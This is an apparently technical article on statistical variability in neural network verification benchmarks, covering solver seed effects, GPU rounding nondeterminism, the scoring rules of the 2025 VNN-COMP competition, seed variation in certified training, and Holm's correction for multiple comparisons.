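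IBM's *Evaluating variability* describes a tool in its CPLEX solver that solves a problem repeatedly with different random seeds. Gurobi, another solver company, tells users who are comparing alternatives not to draw conclusions from a single run of each.

In a larger experiment, reported in *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems, with a four-hour limit. Running times were stable for many problems but varied enormously for a minority. SCIP solved one of these in well under a minute in most runs, yet reached the limit in 11 of the 100. A normal distribution of log times does not describe such a problem well, because a problem that SCIP usually solves far below the limit can still time out. SCIP also solved a problem that nobody had solved before in two of its 100 runs, once after two minutes and once after nearly three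 hours.

*To Race or Not to Race?*, a follow-up by Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), reports results that can be used to estimate the effect on a benchmark. Of 994 problems, SCIP solved 113 with some seeds and not with others. On these 113, a single run succeeded 47% of the time, and at least one of four runs succeeded 71% of the time. If each problem had the same 47% chance of being solved in a run, at least one of four runs would succeed 92% of the time. SCIP must therefore solve many of the 113 almost always or almost never. If p, the probability of solving a given problem in one run, follows a beta distribution across the 113, the two success rates imply that p(1 − p) averages about 0.13, about half its maximum of 0.25.

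A list of 200 problems with the same mix would include about 23 borderline ones. The solved fraction would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 percentage points across runs, and two runs would disagree on about six problems. Both figures are close to those in the invented example with ten borderline instances at p = 0.5. They apply to one solver with a four-hour limit, and a verifier with a 100-second limit could vary more or less.

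In the follow-up, results differed even when the seed stayed the same. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender compared ordinary SCIP with a system that starts the same way and launches extra copies only if an early measurement suggests that they would help. On 60 of the 130 test problems it launched none, so both methods ran a single copy of SCIP with the same seed. The new system still proved two of those 60 that ordinary SCIP did not prove within the two-hour limit. The researchers attribute this to variation in how the runs executed on the computing cluster. Overall, their system solved every problem that ordinary SCIP solved and four more, and they report an exact McNemar p-value of 0.125.

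Run-to-run variation can also make a solver seem to improve when developers select instances by their results. Lodi and Tramontani recount a demonstration by Fischetti and Monaci, who chose 38 problems on which CPLEX had been slow. They made nine versions of this set by adding a constraint that had no effect on the solutions and shuffling the variables. CPLEX was faster on average on eight of the nine versions, by 8% to 25%. Some of the 38 problems had been chosen only because the first run was unlucky, so almost any change would have looked like an improvement.

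The same thing happens with verdicts. In the 200-instance example, one run leaves about 80 unsolved, including five of the ten borderline ones. A developer who tests a new version only on those 80 will see it solve two or three more on average, even if it is no better than the old one. The new version cannot do worse, because the old version solved none of those 80. A fair test requires new runs of both versions on all 200 instances.

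## GPU arithmetic and differences between machines

A verifier may reach different verdicts on two computers, even with a fixed seed and no other programs running. Computers round the result of almost every addition, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual type in neural network software, has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Around 100 million the gap is 8, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, and

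(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers both sums give 1, but the same problem appears at 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵.

The effect is usually much smaller. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added up lists of random 64-bit numbers, shuffled them and added them again. The total changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a list of 100 numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million. Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic are about 500 million times larger, so the differences would be roughly 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁴.

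### What changes the order

A GPU adds a long list of numbers by splitting it among thousands of threads. In one common method, each group of threads adds its numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, until one total remains. A single thread then adds the groups' totals in a fixed order, so the result is the same every time on the same machine. In another method, each group adds its total to a shared sum as soon as it finishes. Each addition is an atomic hardware operation, which other threads can't interrupt, so no total is lost. However, the order of the additions depends on which group finishes first, and that can change from run to run.

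Parallel programs on ordinary processors have the same problem. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran one such sum ten times and got five different results, while a version with a fixed order gave the same result every time. They also tested the common assumption that these differences are normally distributed. The assumption held approximately on GPUs when groups of threads added their totals to the shared sum, but not when each thread added its own number directly. A safety margin of a few standard deviations may therefore be too small.

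Many verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, which uses PyTorch, leave such sums to a general library. Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested the PyTorch operations whose documentation warns of varying results, and found that nine of them varied on one GPU. One of the nine is transposed convolution, which verifiers in the CROWN family use to carry bounds backwards through a convolutional layer. In the worst setting, the outputs of its two-dimensional form differed between runs by an average of 4.5 millionths of their value.

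The order in which a GPU adds numbers can also depend on how many inputs it processes together. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built a digit classifier with a hidden switch that depends on the order of a single sum. In PyTorch on a GPU, the classifier was right on 98.11% of test images when it processed them ten at a time and on 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. An ordinary network would show differences only in the last digits of its outputs. Verifiers bound subproblems in batches, and a GPU with more memory can hold larger batches, so it may compute the same bound in a different order.

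GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, and libraries divide the work to suit each model. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same network on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The results differed even though they used the same seed, the same software version and the library's deterministic settings.

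### What deterministic settings fix and cost

Deterministic settings make a library choose methods that work in a fixed order, so that runs on one type of GPU agree exactly. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that this slows a plain sum little or not at all. The best fixed-order method was 0.2% slower than the fastest method on one NVIDIA GPU and 4.5% slower on another, and a fixed-order method was the fastest on an AMD GPU. An operation that adds values into selected rows of a table slowed much more, from 13 microseconds to 161. For a related operation, the deterministic setting produced an error message instead of a result. These results are from 2024, and later software may behave differently.

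Small differences also accumulate during training. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times with that table operation as the only source of variation, and got 1,000 different sets of weights. All the networks fitted the data about equally well. Training took 0.48 seconds with the deterministic version of the operation and 0.18 seconds with the nondeterministic one.

To get identical results on different GPU types, Srivastava and colleagues computed in 64 bits and rounded to 32 after each step. This removes most differences, but it fails when two machines' results lie on either side of a rounding boundary, because one machine then rounds up and the other down. In one of their examples, adding 10.02, 13.162813… and 0.2 in two different orders gives almost the same 32-bit total, but after rounding to 16 bits, one total is 23.375 and the other is about 23.391. They therefore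 recorded which way the first machine rounded in close cases and made the second machine do the same.

### How a rounding difference reaches the results table

If a lower bound is +0.0000002 on one machine and −0.0000001 on another, the verifier proves the property only on the first. This should seldom happen to the bound for a whole instance. Suppose the bounds for 200 instances are spread evenly between −1 and 1, or 100 per unit. If rounding shifts every bound by 0.00001, the expected number of sign changes is 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001. A long search with a million subproblems, whose bounds are spread the same way, would have about five. A subproblem whose bound turns negative needs at least one more split, which usually takes very little time.

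Splitting on a different ReLU can have a much larger effect. If two ReLUs have scores of 0.4183021 and 0.4183020, a change in the last digit can reverse their order. The verifier then splits on the other one, and the verdict can change if the run time is close to the limit, as with a random tie-break. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many verdicts change when a verifier moves to another type of GPU.

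Counterexamples are especially sensitive to rounding because many attacks stop as soon as the label changes. At that point the wrong class's score may be only 0.0000004 higher than the correct class's. On a machine that adds the same numbers in a different order, the correct class's score may be 0.0000002 higher, and the counterexample fails.

### Two rankings from one competition

The 2025 organisers scored the results twice because of failed counterexamples like this. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the failures to rounding differences between hardware, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. Such a failure matters most when another tool has reported a proof on the same instance. Under the rules, the proof stands unless the counterexample is shown to be valid, in which case the tool that reported the proof loses 150 points.

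Scoring with zero tolerance produced different rankings from scoring that allowed counterexamples an error of 10⁻⁶. Each of the 16 main-track benchmarks contributes up to 100 points to the overall score.

| Tool | Score with zero tolerance | Place | Score with tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1 | 1600.0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2 | 1360.1 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 3 | 1218.5 | 3 |
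| CORA | 987.2 | 4 | 954.6 | 4 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 5 | 697.3 | 6 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 6 | 740.8 | 5 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 7 | 529.0 | 7 |

The tolerance turned 433 credited proofs into penalties. SobolBox had 382 of them, all on safeNLP, where its score fell from 6,950 to −54,170 points. Its developer describes its "verified" answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since they come from sampling. The other 51 penalties were on CIFAR-100, SoundnessBench and MetaRoom.

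Every tool had the same number of credited counterexamples in both rankings, so with zero tolerance, tools could earn points for both a proof and a counterexample on the same instance. On CIFAR-100, NNV's 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN's 29 counterexamples add up to 219 on 200 instances, so at least 19 instances must have been credited with both.

With the tolerance, penalties on those 19 instances lowered NNV's CIFAR-100 score from 1,900 points to −1,140 and moved it from first place to last on that benchmark. Its overall score fell by 100 points as a result, which put nnenum ahead of it in fifth place. nnenum had not taken part in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and none of its own answers changed status.

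α,β-CROWN had no counterexample for exactly 171 instances, so NNV's remaining 171 proofs cover all of them, including the 71 that α,β-CROWN could not resolve. This may be because NNV used conformal prediction, a probabilistic method that estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which benchmarks NNV used it on, so its use on CIFAR-100 is not established. NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet, whose network has as many convolutional layers as the smaller CIFAR-100 network. This is some circumstantial evidence that NNV used a different method on CIFAR-100.

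On MetaRoom, PyRAT fell from first place to fifth, and from 1,000 points to 680, because two of its proofs were rejected. Those proofs may still be correct. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds allow for floating-point rounding. MetaRoom's input regions come from camera movements as small as a hundred-thousandth of a metre, so some pixel ranges may be so narrow that a tolerance of one millionth noticeably enlarges them. A counterexample just outside the original region does not refute a proof about that region.

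On SoundnessBench, where any reported proof must be false, the tolerant scoring was clearly better. Besides NeuralSAT's 12 proofs, it rejected 18 from CORA.

The organisers changed the rule for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample's input must now lie exactly inside the permitted region, and that the organisers rerun the network on a CPU with a fixed software version. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and can lead to a penalty for a tool that claimed a proof. If the output is only within 10⁻⁴ of breaking it, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot be used against a proof, so contradictory answers can both earn points. Under this rule, NNV would probably have kept its credit for the 19 proofs, because the counterexamples against them failed an exact replay.

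Fixing the software makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle which answer is right in very close cases. A tolerance does not settle this either, because it only moves the point at which two machines can disagree, as the rounding boundary did in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues. With a tolerance of 0.0001, for example, a counterexample could miss by 0.00009999 on one machine and be accepted, but miss by 0.00010001 on another and be rejected.

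### Random noise and systematic error

Averaging repeated runs reduces random noise, such as the effect of threads finishing in a different order. Systematic error affects every run in the same direction, so it stays in the average. Let b be the systematic error in a certified fraction and σ the standard deviation between independent runs. The average of R runs then has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/R

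Suppose all 19 of NNV's rejected proofs are false, an error of 9.5 percentage points on 200 instances, and σ is 0.8 points. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is then 9.53 points for one run and 9.50 points for the average of 100 runs.

A larger benchmark would not correct the inflation either. If NNV reported proofs on 95% of 20,000 similar instances, the confidence interval would narrow to 94.7–95.3% but still be centered on the same inflated figure.

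Differences between machines can belong to either category. Repeating a run on one machine with deterministic settings gives the same rounding each time, so the results can agree perfectly and still differ from those on another machine. Runs on several machines can average out this difference. If τ is the standard deviation between machines, the average of R runs on each of M machines has variance

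τ²/M + σ²/(MR)

If the standard deviation is τ = 1 point between machines and σ = 0.8 points between runs on the same machine, the mean of ten runs on one machine has a standard deviation of 1.03 points. Splitting the ten runs evenly across five machines reduces this to 0.51 points. Neither plan would reveal a bug that affects every machine in the same way.

### Proofs about exact arithmetic

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the deployed network. Its proof normally concerns an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds the results of its calculations. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the ideal network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed one. They show that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound.

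In the hardest example from Szász and colleagues, a unit inside the network adds 512 ones, a large number ω (2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic) and −ω, in that order. A verifier that adds from left to right gets exactly 512, so its bounds exclude 0. But a machine that adds in a different order may get 0, because if ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding. They connected this unit to a backdoor that changes the network's predictions when the total is 0.

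Eight verifiers were tested in ten configurations on 100 images of digits, using a network with a backdoor that can change the images' labels. A practically sound verifier should therefore have certified none of the images, but every configuration certified at least one, including β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method on which α,β-CROWN builds. All ten also failed on a network with a backdoor that responds to a change between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic.

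These networks were deliberately built as attacks, so the results do not show how many ordinary certificates are false. Szász and colleagues tried eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size, and the backdoor with 512 ones stayed inactive in all of them. A milder version, which six of the ten configurations missed, became active in one of the eight combinations. On an ordinary network, rounding should matter mainly when the proved margin is tiny.

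Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. A verifier could instead allow for every possible order. When a computer adds n numbers, the rounding error in any order is at most

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. For the 514 numbers in the example, the limit is about 1,026, so the possible totals include 0. This allowance is usually much larger than the real error, and it would grow from layer to layer and make many true properties impossible to prove. Szász and colleagues expect that practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the machine. If the order of operations is fixed and known, for example, a verifier can compute its bounds in the same order and with the same precision.

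Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, which can reveal behavior that a proof about real numbers would miss. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. In real arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

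Manino and colleagues collected 912 small C programs with neural network code, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe, and ran eight general software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the remaining 86%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. These tools do not compete in VNN-COMP, so their error rate does not apply to published certified fractions. But the results show that tools designed to follow the computer's actual arithmetic are not yet reliable enough to check those fractions.

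## Variation between networks trained with different seeds

Training with a new seed produces a different network, and a verifier may prove more about one network than about another trained the same way. Random starts, time limits and rounding, by contrast, change what a verifier reports about a given network.

An engineer who wants to install one network can ignore variation between seeds, because the proofs concern only that network. But a claim that method A trains more robust networks than method B is about all the networks each method could produce, so supporting it requires results from several networks per method.

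Let SD be the standard deviation of the certified fraction between networks that differ only in their seeds. The average over r networks has a standard error of SD/√r. If both methods have the same SD and a researcher trains r networks with each, the variances add, and

standard error of the difference = √(SD²/r + SD²/r) = SD · √(2/r)

If the standard deviation across seeds is 3 points for each method, the standard error of the difference between two methods' means is 4.2 points with one network per method, 2.4 with three and 1.3 with ten. A gap needs to be at least about twice the standard error to count as evidence that the methods differ.

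Using the same seeds for both training methods does not create matched pairs the way running two verifiers on the same instances does. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can alter a network's predictions as much as changing the seed, although the result depends on how long training lasts. Changing the method disturbs training far more than changing one bit does.

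### Ten networks that differ only in their seeds

Le and Cao measured this variation on small four-layer ResNet image classifiers. They trained ten on MNIST digits and ten to classify pictures of the surface of Mars as with or without frost. They stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for Mars. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network at several radii, with a limit of five minutes per instance. An image counted as robust if the network's prediction stayed the same everywhere within the radius, even if that prediction was wrong.

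The table gives their results, with one calculated column, the "chance limit", which the next part explains.

| Images | Radius | Mean certified fraction | SD between networks | Chance limit | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 3.9 points | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 96.6% |
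| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 41.6% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 45.5% |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 73.3% |

The largest gap between the best and worst of ten networks was 83 percentage points. For comparison, values distributed uniformly between 0 and 100% have a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points.

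Accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. Le and Cao stress this contrast, which is as large as 500 to 1 on MNIST, but it is partly a result of their stopping rule. The rule ended every run soon after it crossed the same accuracy threshold, so accuracy was nearly constant by design. Training length could still vary, which may explain some of the variation in robustness.

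### How much of the variation is genuine

Two networks can be equally robust on the whole population of images and still have different scores on a list of 100, because one happens to fail on a few more of the listed images. Jordan derived a way of separating such accidents from genuine differences. Let qᵢ be the share of seeds whose network succeeds on image i. If successes on different images are independent from seed to seed, the score on n images has variance Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/n², as with repeated runs of a verifier. Any excess over this is evidence that some networks are better than others:

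genuine variance ≈ n/(n − 1) · [observed variance − Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/n²]

Jordan applied the formula to the ordinary accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers, training 60,000 networks at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the training images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the test set, but the estimated genuine standard deviation was only 0.03 points. The fully trained networks were almost equally good, so picking the one with the highest test score would have been useless. After only four passes, the two standard deviations were 0.56 and 0.52 points, so the differences were nearly all genuine.

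Le and Cao do not give the qᵢ, but the sum divided by n² cannot exceed q̄(1 − q̄)/n, where q̄ is the mean certified fraction. The chance limit in the table is the square root of that bound. On MNIST at 0.007, chance accounts for at most 5.0² of the observed variance of 28.9², or 3%, so a longer list of images would not remove the differences between those networks. On Mars, the observed standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii, where chance alone could produce 4.2 to 5.0, so much of that variation may come from using a short list.

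Le and Cao, following Jordan, split the list of images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. They found a strong correlation on MNIST and a weak one on Mars, and concluded that a "lucky" seed cannot be relied on to stay lucky on new images.

The Mars correlations are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Each half has only 50 images, compared with 5,000 in Jordan's. Chance can shift a score on 50 images by 7 points, which is more than the networks' total spread at most radii. This noise lowers the correlation even when some networks really are more robust. Each correlation also uses only ten networks, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation, 31.1%, is about −40% to 79%.

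A rough correction is possible. If each half's score is the network's genuine level plus independent noise, a correlation c between the halves implies that

genuine SD ≈ observed SD · √(2c/(1 + c))

This gives 4.1 of the 5.9 points at the Mars radius with the lowest correlation, 10.9 of the 11.8 points at the largest Mars radius, and 28.8 of the 28.9 points on MNIST.

The high MNIST correlations are a problem for comparing training methods, but they help anyone who needs one robust network. That person can train ten networks, keep the one with the most certificates and expect it to stay ahead on similar digits. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to be tuned on the verification results. Their objection applies to the selected network's score, which is biased upwards, but not to the proofs themselves. Verifying that network on fresh images removes the bias.

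### Steep curves

The MNIST networks vary so much partly because Le and Cao measured them where the certified fraction falls steeply. The mean drops from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. If two networks have the same curve except that one is shifted by 0.001, their certified fractions in this range differ by about 30 points. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to about 0.001 in radius, which is 14% of 0.007.

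For Mars at a radius of 0.0007, the same conversion uses a slope of 6.9 points per 0.0001, so the standard deviation of 6.3 points becomes 0.00009, or 13% of the radius. The seed's effect is nearly the same for both data sets when measured in radius, although it seems over four times as large for digits as for frost when measured in points.

The 28.9-point figure depends on the radius and is not a general property of MNIST networks. At a much smaller radius, nearly every image would be certified for all ten networks, and at a much larger one hardly any would be, so the standard deviation would be close to zero in both cases. The variation still matters, because papers normally report certified fractions at a fixed radius.

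### The survey of eleven papers

Le and Cao compared their standard deviations with the largest improvement reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness, published between 2019 and 2026. These improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, with a median of 5. Le and Cao mark all 11 papers as reporting no confidence intervals.

They then tested whether the true standard deviation between seeds exceeds the gains. If s is the standard deviation observed among r networks and σ₀ the gain, the quantity

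(r − 1) · s²/σ₀²

follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom when the true standard deviation equals σ₀ and the certified fractions are normally distributed. For MNIST and the largest gain, it is 9 × 28.9²/9.85², or about 77, and p is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. For Mars, p is 0.171 against the largest gain and 0.0456 against the second largest, 8.5 points. Le and Cao conclude that most of the published gains are "likely unconvincing".

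The MNIST test is conclusive for the networks it covers. The Mars test is fragile because it uses the largest of six standard deviations, 11.8 points. The other five are at most 6.3 points, which is below five of the 11 gains. Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. These six are not independent, since they use the same networks, but even a small correction for multiple testing would raise the p-value of 0.0456 above 0.05.

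A gain is also better compared with the standard error of the difference than with SD. With one network per method, that standard error is √2 · SD, so a gain has to exceed about 2.8 SD to be significant, and one only somewhat larger than SD can still be chance. With enough seeds, even a gain much smaller than SD can be well established.

The weakest step is applying results from one kind of network to another. Le and Cao used ordinary training, with no attempt to make their networks robust, while the surveyed papers propose methods for making networks robust. *Certified Training* (2022), with a gain of 7.26 points, trains networks to be easy to verify and tests them on complete test sets. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), with the smallest gain, replaces the usual neurons with ones that compute distances. *Enhancing Certified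 Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a method that was not designed to certify robustness against the kind of perturbation in Le and Cao's experiment. The variation between seeds would have to be measured separately for each of these methods.

One of the 11 papers already measures variation between training runs. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which has the largest gain in the survey, reports means and standard deviations for ten MNIST models, each trained five times. It describes the standard deviations of the verified error as very small. These figures contradict Le and Cao's statement that none of the papers reports any estimate of uncertainty, although they are not confidence intervals.

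### Networks trained for certified robustness

Ordinary training reduces a network's error on the training images, while certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst error in a region around each image. Most current methods compute this bound by interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of possible values through the network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, give the example of y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output between 0 and 2, and y between 0 and 2, which proves that y is never negative.

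Mao and colleagues trained networks with six IBP-based methods, using three seeds for each method and radius. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) repeats training three more times for two methods at one radius. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) gives results for ten seeds of plain IBP on two small networks, one fully connected and one convolutional. Kaulen and colleagues retrained each of their selected configurations with three seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points.

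| Source | Images and radius | Seeds or runs | SD of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | MNIST, 0.1 | 3 per method | 0.03–0.10 points |
| | MNIST, 0.3 | 3 per method | 0.05–0.21 |
| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3 per method | 0.09–0.68 |
| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3 per method | 0.18–0.62 |
| | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 3 per method | 0.19–0.42 |
| *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (CC-IBP method) | 3 further runs | 0.29 |
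| *On the Paradox of Certified Training* | MNIST, 0.3, convolutional | 10 | 0.56 |
| | MNIST, 0.3, fully connected | 10 | 2.45 |
| | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3, convolutional | 10 | 0.86 |
| | Fashion-MNIST, 0.3, fully connected | 10 | 1.82 |

All of these are far below 28.9 points, and most are below one point. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is very rough, since the true value could plausibly be half or six times as large. Agreement across methods makes the estimates more reliable. If the six methods share one standard deviation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the combined estimate is 0.42 points, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.70.

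These experiments do not establish that certified training makes networks consistent across seeds, because none of them changes the training method alone. They also differ in network size, radius, length of training and number of test images. Such an effect is plausible, since certified training pushes every network towards the same target at the test radius, whereas ordinary training leaves robustness to chance. Choosing the same radius for both kinds of network would be difficult. Mao and colleagues also trained networks to resist attacks without any certified bound, and their verifier certified none of the first ten images on those networks within 1,000 seconds per image.

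How many of the 11 surveyed gains are significant depends on the standard deviation between seeds. If it is 0.68 points, the largest in the work by Mao and colleagues, a gain measured with one network per method is significant when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × 0.68, or 1.9 points, and all 11 gains do. If it is 2.45 points, as for the fully connected MNIST network, the threshold is 6.8 points and only four gains exceed it. Both calculations make the papers' results look stronger than they are, because Le and Cao recorded only the largest gain from each paper.

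Many comparisons between recent methods involve much smaller gaps. In the main results of Mao and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the methods MTL-IBP and SABR have certified accuracies of 64.41% and 63.61%. Their averages over three seeds are 64.00% and 63.62%, so the gap falls from 0.80 to 0.38 points. With a standard deviation of 0.42, the standard error of the difference is 0.42 × √(2/3), or 0.34 points, so there is no good evidence that either method is better. Both are clearly better than plain IBP, which averages 55.32%. At 8/255, that advantage disappears, and the averages of five of the six methods, including plain IBP, lie between 34.89% and 35.32%.

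Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed. This is stricter than most papers but still too lenient for comparing single runs. If two methods are equally good and both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, single runs of each will differ by more than 0.5 points 48% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, this happens 24% of the time.

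### Seeds and tuning

Researchers usually try many training settings and publish the best result, which favours settings that happened to get a lucky seed. For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 settings, training once with each, and kept those that no other setting beat on both ordinary and certified accuracy. When they retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can favour "lucky" settings and exclude unlucky ones that are better on average, but say that repeating every run would take too much computation.

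*On the Paradox of Certified Training* tuned its MNIST settings with one seed, which later turned out to be the best of ten on both networks. On the fully connected network, that seed gave a certified accuracy of 74.0%, while the average over the ten seeds was 70.7%. For Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the paper reused the MNIST settings without further tuning. The same seed then gave 40.4% on the fully connected network, slightly below the average of 41.5%.

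The difference is large enough to affect a comparison. In the published MNIST results for that network, IBP leads a variant of a method called CROWN-IBP by 74.0% to 70.5%. Replacing IBP's figure with its ten-seed average reduces the lead from 3.5 points to 0.2. IBP's lead over two other methods, which certified about 57%, remains above 13 points, more than five times the standard deviation between IBP's seeds. However, the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training for the other methods and check whether their results vary as little.

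## Uncertainty in rankings of many verifiers

A competition ranks many tools at once, and the full ranking is less certain than any single comparison within it. A ranking of seven tools has six neighbouring pairs. If each pair had a 95% chance of being in the right order, independently of the others, the whole ranking would have only a 74% chance of being right.

The distance between the top and bottom of a table also exaggerates real differences. Suppose seven verifiers each solve 80% of all instances, and each runs on its own random sample of 200. On average, the scores of any two would differ by 3.2 percentage points, but the highest and lowest scores would differ by 7.6. Running all the verifiers on the same instances usually shrinks both differences, but the one between the highest and lowest scores is still larger than the one between a typical pair.

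### Hundreds of comparisons

The main track of the 2025 competition had seven tools and 16 benchmarks, although some tools skipped some benchmarks. Seven tools make 21 pairs, which gives 336 comparisons over 16 benchmarks. If all the tools were equally good and a test had an error rate of exactly 5%, about 17 of the 336 would look significant by chance. Kaulen and colleagues' per-benchmark tables allow 249 comparisons, of which about 12 would be false positives under the same assumptions. The exact McNemar test would produce fewer because its error rate is below 5% when counts are small.

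The statistician Sture Holm published a simple correction for such false positives in 1979. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compare the i-th with

α/(m + 1 − i)

where α is usually 0.05. Declare a difference for each p-value below its threshold, and stop at the first one that is not. The chance of even one false positive in the whole set is then at most α. To see why, suppose m₀ of the m pairs have no real difference. When the procedure makes its first false positive, it has rejected at most m − m₀ others, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls that low is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α, even if the tests are not independent.

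The table applies the correction to the comparison of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on all 16 benchmarks of 2025 and shows the five smallest p-values. Where the totals and run times do not determine the split, the table uses the one least favourable to α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Exact p | Holm's threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys (networks in computer systems) | 10⁻²² | 0.0031 | yes |
| safeNLP | 0.0020 | 0.0033 | yes |
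| SoundnessBench | 0.0078 | 0.0036 | no |
| TinyImageNet | 0.013 | 0.0038 | no |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.07 | 0.0042 | no |

Without the correction, the first four would count as significant. With the most favourable splits, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 would also count as significant, but SoundnessBench still would not.

Holm's correction is hard to satisfy on small benchmarks. With 21 pairs on one benchmark, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0024, which requires at least ten discordant instances that all favour the same tool, compared with six without correction. With all 336 comparisons, it requires 14. Cersyve has only 12 instances, so a result on it could pass only after results on other benchmarks with smaller p-values had passed. A researcher who needs only one comparison, and chooses it before seeing the results, does not need the correction.

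### Equal weights for unequal benchmarks

The competition ranks tools by an overall score instead of by tests. A tool's points on a benchmark (10 for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one) become a score from 0 to 100:

benchmark score = 100 × (tool's points)/(most points earned by any tool)

Negative totals count as zero, and the overall score is the sum over benchmarks. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, whatever its size. If the best tool solves every instance, one instance is worth 8.3 points on cersyve and 0.09 points on safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances.

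This weighting magnifies the noise from small benchmarks. If a tool has an 80% chance of solving each instance independently, its score has a standard deviation of 11.5 points on a benchmark of 12 instances and 1.2 points on one of 1,080. When the two scores are added, the small benchmark accounts for 99% of the variance.

Wrong answers magnify the uncertainty further, because each one cancels 15 correct ones. In 2025, CORA answered 11 of the cersyve instances correctly and one wrongly, for a total of −40 points and a score of zero. If it had given no answer on that instance, its score would have been 91.7. CORA also gave one wrong answer on safeNLP, which lowered its score there by only 1.4 points.

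A tool's score can also depend on another tool's results. NNV's 190 reported proofs on CIFAR-100 set the maximum for that benchmark at 1,900 points, so α,β-CROWN scored 67.9 there. If NNV had not entered, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100.

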